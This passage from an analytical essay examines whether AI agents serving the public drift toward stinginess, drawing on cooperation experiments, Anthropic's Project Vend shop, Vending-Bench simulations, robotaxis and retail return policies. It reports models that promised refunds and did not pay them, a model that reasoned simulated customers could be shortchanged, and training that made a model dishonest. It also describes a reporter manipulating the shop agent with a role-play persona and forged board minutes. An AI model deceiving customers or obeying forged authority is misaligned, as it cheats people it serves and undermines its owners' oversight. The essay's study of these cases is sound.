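| Human, chat before every round | 76% | not reported |

When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human. Cooperation was eight percentage points higher with the AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the gap shrank to three points in the last three games.

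Even without chat, participants could expect to earn less by exploiting the AI than by cooperating with it. Mutual cooperation paid each side 30 points a round, and mutual defection paid 17. If only one side defected, it got 37 points and the other got nothing. The AI mostly played tit for tat, so a participant who always cooperated could expect 30 × 5 = 150 points over an average game of five rounds. One who always defected could expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105, which was worth £3.60 less. Yet about 40% of participants without chat behaved most like unconditional defectors. Mutual cooperation in their condition rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three, so some of them probably learned from experience that cooperation earned more, as others had learned from the chat.

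When the AI stated a rule in the chat, it was nearly always some form of reciprocity. But the experiment doesn't show whether people cooperated because they knew the rule or because they had made a promise. If knowing the rule is enough, a shop could publish its agent's policy instead of having a chat, but if promises matter, the agent should ask for one. In the chats with the AI, people who promised to cooperate if the other side did almost always kept their word, while those who threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only about half the time.

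Another weakness of the comparison is that Anwar and Georgalos did not test pairs of people without chat, so they can't tell whether there was a machine penalty for chat to remove. They also ran the sessions with AI chat at one university and the other two kinds of session at another. The different locations are unlikely to explain the rise from 49% to 84%, but they might explain some of the small gap between human and AI partners.

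Other experiments support the main result. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), participants played with partners that proposed to cooperate and then kept their word. About 60% to 80% of participants did the same, whether their partner was a human or an AI. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2018 study in which even ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines.

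### Why high cooperation hides people's strategies

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best explained participants' choices. With chat before every round, about 40% of participants with an AI partner behaved most like unconditional cooperators, and none behaved most like tit for tat players. With human partners, 15% behaved most like unconditional cooperators and 40% like tit for tat players. These results alone do not establish that people who can talk to an AI will cooperate with it whatever it does.

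The data can't support that conclusion. If both sides cooperated for five rounds, an unconditional cooperator, a tit for tat player and a grim trigger player would all make the same choices. They would differ only after somebody defected. Only about 16% of rounds with chat came after a defection in the same game, compared with 47% without chat, so the estimates for participants with chat depend on a small part of the data.

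Those few defections also reveal little about how people respond to a bad agent, because people usually defected first. When cooperation broke down, the human was the first to defect in 82% to 95% of games with chat and in more than 99% of games without it. Because the agent so rarely mistreated anyone, the estimates are very weak evidence that a firm could make its agent less generous without losing cooperation.

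### How forgiving language models are

GPT-5.2 was generous in opening with cooperation but not in forgiving. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and often kept punishing until the game ended. People punished 32% to 72% of defections, depending on the condition, for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average.

These lengths probably exaggerate the difference, because a tit for tat player keeps defecting as long as its partner does, and many participants without chat defected persistently. But only about 3% of the AI's moves without chat departed from the strategies that best fitted its play, so it can't have forgiven often.

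The AI was stricter than it needed to be, since it could have forgiven half of all defections and still given a self-interested partner a reason to cooperate. Against a partner that forgives a share q of defections, someone who always defects in this game expects 105 + 80q points, compared with 150 for always cooperating. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as long as q is no more than 56%. Defecting only every other round earns no more than cooperating until q exceeds about 71%.

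Strictness did little harm in this experiment because the game carried out every move correctly, so no cycle of retaliation could start by accident. An agent that plays like GPT-5.2 could do worse with real customers than in the laboratory if those customers retaliate after a mistake.

Results for older models are mixed. Anwar and Georgalos cite one study in which GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection, and another in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents mostly played cooperative strategies such as tit for tat and unconditional cooperation. In both studies, the models hardly responded to how likely another round was. This may be a bigger problem than strictness, because an agent that ignores how likely a customer is to return may be too strict with loyal customers or too lenient with strangers.

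Developers have released several newer models since these tests, and prompts also affect how a model plays. A firm should probably test its own agent's forgiveness instead of relying on results for other models.

### Fair agents and cooperative agents

The Chinese experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* removed the incentive that comes from playing the same partner repeatedly. Its 1,152 participants, mostly students, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Before each round, both players sent two messages. Some participants played with people and others with agents built on GPT-4, with one of three personas. The selfish agent tried to maximise only its own score, and the cooperative agent tried to maximise the joint score. The fair agent balanced its own interests with the joint interest, but gave its own slightly more weight.

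When students knew what their partner was, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and least with selfish ones. The pattern was the same among students who knew only that their partner might be a machine.

All three kinds of agent were good at getting students to agree to cooperate, but students broke their promises more often to cooperative agents than to fair ones. Cooperative agents always kept their own promises, while fair agents occasionally broke theirs, mainly to avoid a risky or unequal outcome.

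How much students cooperated was most closely related to what they thought other students did. Those with fair agents expected others to cooperate, even more than students in human pairs did. Those with cooperative agents were divided, and many expected others to exploit the agent. An agent known to help everyone may therefore encourage exploitation partly because each user assumes that others are already exploiting it.

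People in the study also cooperated most where agents broke a few promises. This is weak evidence that broken promises help, because the analysis combined all three personas, and fair agents differed from the others in more than how often they kept their promises. A shop whose agent breaks promises to honest customers would probably lose those customers. It could try to get the same benefit honestly by promising to help only if the customer cooperates too.

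### Rewards and punishments

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the power to reward and punish could close the gap. Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, players chose how many tokens to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player who contributed a token got back only 0.4 of it, and each of the other three also received 0.4.

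Some participants knew that their partners were people. Others believed that all three were machines, although they too were people. This deception ensured that any difference came from what participants believed and not from how machines play. The table shows how much less they gave when they believed that their partners were machines:

| What players could do after each round | Gap in tokens per round (95% confidence interval) |
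|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward other players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish other players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions in both kinds of group, so the gap between them remained. When both were available, participants who believed their partners were machines gave 1.8 tokens more than with only one. Those who knew their partners were human gave about one token less, though that difference could be due to chance. The gap may therefore have closed partly because adding the second tool did not increase contributions in the human groups.

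People used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the possibility of punishment probably mattered more than punishment itself. When only rewards were available, participants who had just earned two or three from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, perhaps to see how little they could get away with. This tendency disappeared when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the data and describe their explanation as exploratory.

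The explanation is plausible for AI agents, since users can easily test how little an agent will accept. A shop could offer a loyalty discount while keeping the option to refuse a claim, and it might seldom need to refuse anyone. Keeping some human staff may also help. Participants who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines gave as much as those in all-human groups, although this comparison was also exploratory.

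### From participants to customers

The best-supported of these measures is a conversation in which the agent explains how it will respond. But the agent also has to do what it says, and the cooperative agents in China show that a friendly conversation is not enough when people can exploit the agent freely. Repeated interaction lets the agent respond as it said it would, though many people still defect if they haven't been told that it will. Only one experiment supports combining rewards with punishments. A firm can also avoid assuming that people in Tokyo will treat its agent as Americans do.

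The stakes in these experiments were low. Exploiting the AI in the American trust game earned people an extra 60 cents. A chance to gain $500 through a false refund claim might tempt more people, or it might make them more careful, both because the claim is fraud that the shop may report and because people who would take 60 cents from a machine without guilt may not see themselves as thieves.

The samples were also unusual, since participants were mainly university students or people who do small online tasks for money. In the American experiments, nearly half of those who started failed a comprehension test designed to exclude automated programs and inattentive people. Those who remained understood what they could gain by exploiting their partner. Many customers never work that out, so they may exploit an agent less often than the participants did.

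The experiments limited how much damage any one person could do, because each participant had a fixed number of choices and could not open a second account or run a script. The average cooperation rate in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how much a few persistent exploiters could cost a shop.

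## What deployed shop agents and robotaxis show

In a laboratory experiment, the agent's policy stays fixed however people treat it, whereas the owner of a deployed agent can revise the policy. Deployments therefore test the whole drift argument, not only its claim about people. Companies rarely publish how customers exploit their agents or why they changed an agent's behaviour. The fullest public records come from Anthropic and from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. The public record on robotaxis is thinner, but they deal with the general public.

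### An office shop that gave in to its customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

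Staff talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other customers used those discounts to bargain down prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

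Exploitation explains only part of the shop's losses. The steepest fall in its value came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost because it hadn't researched prices. Claudius also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. An owner who looked only at the accounts might mistake these errors for exploitation by customers. A stricter agent would still have missed the $85 profit on the drinks, and an agent that doesn't know its costs mainly needs better information.

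Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The company suggested better tools and firmer instructions, and in the longer term, reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions. If the drift argument is right, such training will make agents less generous.

### A strict manager and some dull procedures

The second phase used newer models and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up report from December, describes a new supervising agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, the shop's concessions to customers changed as follows:

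| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | down about 80% |
| Items given away | down by half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |

The supervisor, Seymour Cash, was less strict than the first two rows suggest. It denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Customers may have received more in total. Suppose a shop gave 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $15 a month, worth $350. After the same changes, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, worth $490. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt any guard that is a second copy of the agent it supervises.

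Procedures and information helped more. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before it answered a request, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Claudius could also create payment links and collect the money before it ordered anything. The customer then moves first, which in the models of repeat encounters lets an agent deal safely with people it will never see again. These measures don't require the agent to judge who is honest, so they don't turn away honest customers by mistake.

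The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss. The reason is hard to tell, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Customers also changed their behavior. Anthropic reports that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed the claim and eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

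Customers pushed less for discounts while the shop became stricter, so the figures probably overstate how well it would have resisted its original customers. An owner could easily conclude that the strictness had worked and keep all of it.

### The shop in a newsroom

When testing by its own staff slowed, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the first and second setups. The newspaper published its account in December 2025. Over more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then made everything free for a time. In the second setup, she produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring fun to the newsroom, and forged board minutes suspending Seymour Cash's powers. Both agents accepted the forgeries, and prices fell to zero again. The shop also bought the reporters a PlayStation 5 and a live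 fish, and it ended up with a loss of more than $1,000.

The forgery succeeded because the supervisor's authority depended on documents that any customer could supply. A narrow repair would be to let only a known human change who approves spending, and a fixed limit on giveaways would have kept the loss affordable. Neither measure would make the agent less pleasant to ordinary customers. Anthropic had deliberately added no new defences against manipulation, so the test does not show how well an agent with such defences would do.

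The reporters and Anthropic's staff were also unusual customers, because they were trying to break the agent with their employers' approval and nobody risked a ban or a criminal charge. The other early shops had similar customers. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven machines by then, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. More than 500 users had spent over $14,000, or roughly $28 each.

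Better evidence should eventually come from Andon Market, a shop that Andon Labs opened on a San Francisco shopping street in April 2026. An AI agent named Luna manages it, with a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Its customers are members of the public spending their own money, although a shop famous for its AI manager will attract some people who want to test it.

### Simulated shops that keep the refund money

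Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and a model's score is its average final balance over five runs. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run rival machines.

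In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a Vending-Bench record of $8,017. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 had promised customers refunds that it then did not pay. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) presents the result as an AI learning "to play dirty". The instructions had encouraged this by telling the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance.

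Later Arena runs allow a comparison between models that paid refunds and models that didn't:

| Model | Refunds paid | Result against the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none, despite hundreds of requests | earned less |
| GPT-5.5 | every request | earned more |
| Claude Opus 5 | $8.54 over six runs | lost |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $655 | won |

The last two rows come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). If the $655 is also a total for six runs, Opus 5 saved about $108 a run by paying less in refunds than its rival. That is about 1% of the $11,182 it averaged in the single-player test, where it set a new record. These results show that a model could pay refunds and still win, but they don't show that paying refunds raises earnings, because the models differ in many other ways.

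The simulation probably understates the cost of refusing refunds. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A real customer with a faulty product can reverse the card payment, complain to a regulator or shop elsewhere. In the analysis of mistaken refusals, lost future business was the shop's largest cost from a refusal.

The customers in these runs were asking for refunds on faulty goods, not exploiting anyone. An instruction to maximise profit was enough to make some models ungenerous. So if a firm's agent becomes stingier after the firm starts to train or prompt it for profit, that is weak evidence that exploiters caused the change.

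It isn't clear how far this behaviour would carry over to real customers. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could "reasonably skip" a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argued in response that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

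These models date from the first eight months of 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. Their behavior showed no steady trend over that period. Claude models misled or ignored customers in February and April, behaved better in May, partly relapsed in June and ignored refund requests again in July. The drift argument predicts a steady decline, but these results look more like the effect of a developer adjusting its training from one release to the next.

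### Training against exploiters, and its side effects

The improvement in May came with Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company explains that it had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. It then discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better and earned much less. Final balances depended on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

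| | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.7** | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| **Opus 4.8** | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to scammers and to weaker negotiation with other agents, but does not say how much each contributed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". With losses that large, scams must explain a good part of the earnings gap.

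Honesty doesn't explain the whole gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At Max effort it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result. The gap between the two models was $7,945 at Max effort but only $2,184 at High, so the larger figure shouldn't be treated as the amount that honesty cost.

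This episode is the closest documented match to the training version of the drift argument. A developer prepared a model to deal with exploiters, and the model became less honest with others who had done nothing wrong, such as customers owed a refund. The match isn't exact, because Anthropic does not separate the effects of the robustness training and the business training. Anthropic also reversed the change even though the model then earned less, and says it is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty. A developer sells its model for many purposes and has a reputation to protect, so it can have good reasons to accept lower profits in a simulated shop, but a company that sold only shop agents might have decided differently.

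### Robotaxis that other drivers can count on to yield

Self-driving cars had trouble with assertive drivers before robotaxi services existed. The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's test cars had failed to get through a four-way stop in 2009 because it was waiting for the other cars to stop completely, and their drivers kept edging forward. The car was following a rule that the other drivers didn't follow. They probably weren't taking advantage of a machine in particular, since they would have done the same to a hesitant human. Google's engineers later programmed the cars to edge forward too.

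By 2025, Google's project had become Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, and people recognised its cars. Some drivers say they cut in front of a Waymo because they know it will yield. That year, Waymo told the Wall Street Journal that it had made its cars "confidently assertive". It said it did this because passive cars disrupt traffic and because it needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

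People exploited a generous agent, and its owner made it less generous, as the drift argument predicts. But Waymo's explanation for the change would apply even if no other driver had taken advantage of its cars, because a car that waits too long behind a double-parked lorry holds up its passenger and everyone behind it.

Exploitation may still have contributed. Each driver who cuts in adds a few seconds to a trip, and an operator that measures only trip times won't distinguish those seconds from other delays. But the two explanations predict different changes. If Waymo was mainly responding to exploitation, its cars should have changed most at merges and junctions, where other drivers can gain by pushing in, and drivers should now cut in less often. If it mainly wanted efficiency, the cars should also have become quicker where nobody competes with them for space. Waymo does not appear to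 have published figures for 2025 or 2026 that would show which explanation is right. The company's reason seems sufficient on its own, so the case is fairly weak evidence for the drift argument.

The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed a harder version of the problem in 2018, with pedestrians in place of drivers. In his model, a pedestrian and an approaching car play a game of chicken at a crossing. Pedestrians usually avoid stepping in front of a human driver because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If crossing at once saves a pedestrian time worth 5 cents, and being hit would be as bad as losing $500,000, stepping out is worthwhile only when the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in ten million. Few people would trust a human driver that much, but pedestrians might come to trust a machine that always brakes.

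Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity around self-driving cars. Streets might become better for walking, but the cars would be slow in busy areas, so fewer people might want to use them. Passengers and operators would bear the burden, and operators couldn't fix this by making their cars stricter with pedestrians, since no company can let its cars hit people who step out. Cities could respond instead, for example by enforcing jaywalking laws.

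Robotaxis can therefore be assertive mainly with other drivers, who risk damage to their own cars and can be held up in return. A robotaxi can close a gap sooner or take its turn at a junction without threatening anybody's life. This restriction limits how far exploitation can push robotaxis toward aggression, but pedestrians can still exploit them.

An operator can also try to hide that the car drives itself. In 2016, Volvo told the Observer that it planned to leave the self-driving cars in a London trial unmarked, because it expected other drivers to bully them. This would protect the cars without changing how they drive, but it wouldn't work for a robotaxi with visible sensors and no one in the driver's seat.

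### Lenient shops run by people

Shops run by people have faced exploitative customers for much longer, and many of these shops remain lenient. In 2016, Narayan Janakiraman and two colleagues combined the results of 21 papers on return policies. Lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Refunding the full price and asking for little paperwork encouraged people to buy, while accepting more kinds of goods, such as sale items, led to more returns. Giving customers more time to return a product reduced returns, perhaps because people who feel no deadline keep a product until they are used to it.

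Estimates of return fraud vary with the definition. The National Retail Federation, a US trade association, estimated that customers would return 15.8% of what they bought in 2025 and that 9% of returns were fraudulent, which would put fraud at about 1.4% of sales. Appriss Retail and Deloitte counted abuse as well as fraud, and put the total at 15% of returns in 2024, or about 2% of sales. Both estimates rely on what retailers believe about their customers, and Appriss sells software for detecting return fraud, so the true share may be lower.

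Even so, these figures allow a rough estimate of when leniency pays. Suppose that a shop keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales, and that a strict policy would eliminate all fraud at no other cost. To break even, the lenient policy then has to raise sales by about 5% if fraud takes 1.4% of sales, and by about 7% if it takes 2%. No real policy eliminates all fraud, so the increase needed would be smaller, but the cost of handling additional honest returns would push it back up.

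Some shops have nevertheless become stricter. The American clothing retailer L.L.Bean had long accepted returns at any time, however worn the item. In 2018 it limited returns to one year and began to require proof of purchase. The company said a small but growing number of customers were abusing the guarantee, some by returning items they had bought second-hand. It estimated that returned goods it could only destroy had cost it $250 million over five years, or roughly 3% of its sales.

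The L.L.Bean case fits the drift argument better than the Waymo case does, because the company itself blamed exploitation and gave a figure for the loss. But L.L.Bean stopped at a policy still more generous than most competitors'. It still considered older items with defects, so most honest customers lost little. A competitive retailer seems able to tighten its policy once in response to exploitation and then stop, as the models predict if the remaining losses are smaller than the business a stricter policy would drive away.

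An AI agent could end up more or less generous than a human-run shop. Automated claims, and customers who feel less guilt about cheating a machine, would push it to be less generous. But an agent can check purchase records quickly, which makes a narrow rule like L.L.Bean's easier to apply.

### From a change of policy to its cause

One well-documented case can show that an owner made an agent stricter, or fixed a weakness without making it stricter, but not how often either happens. Anthropic published Claudius's failures because they were instructive and funny, but a retailer has little reason to announce that it lowered its agent's refund limit or that its lenient agent works. The published cases could therefore overstate or understate how common drift is.

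Causes are even harder to establish, because owners usually change several things at once and give whichever reason sounds best. A firm with many shops could find out by introducing a stricter agent in a randomly chosen half of them and recording attempted exploitation, refusals of honest customers and profits in each half. To test whether the drift continues, it would then have to track what managers do after exploitation falls. If they leave the agent alone or relax it, exploitation led to only one round of tightening. If they keep tightening it while attempts are falling, something other than current exploitation is driving the change, such as a profit target or the practice of recording every refusal as a saving.
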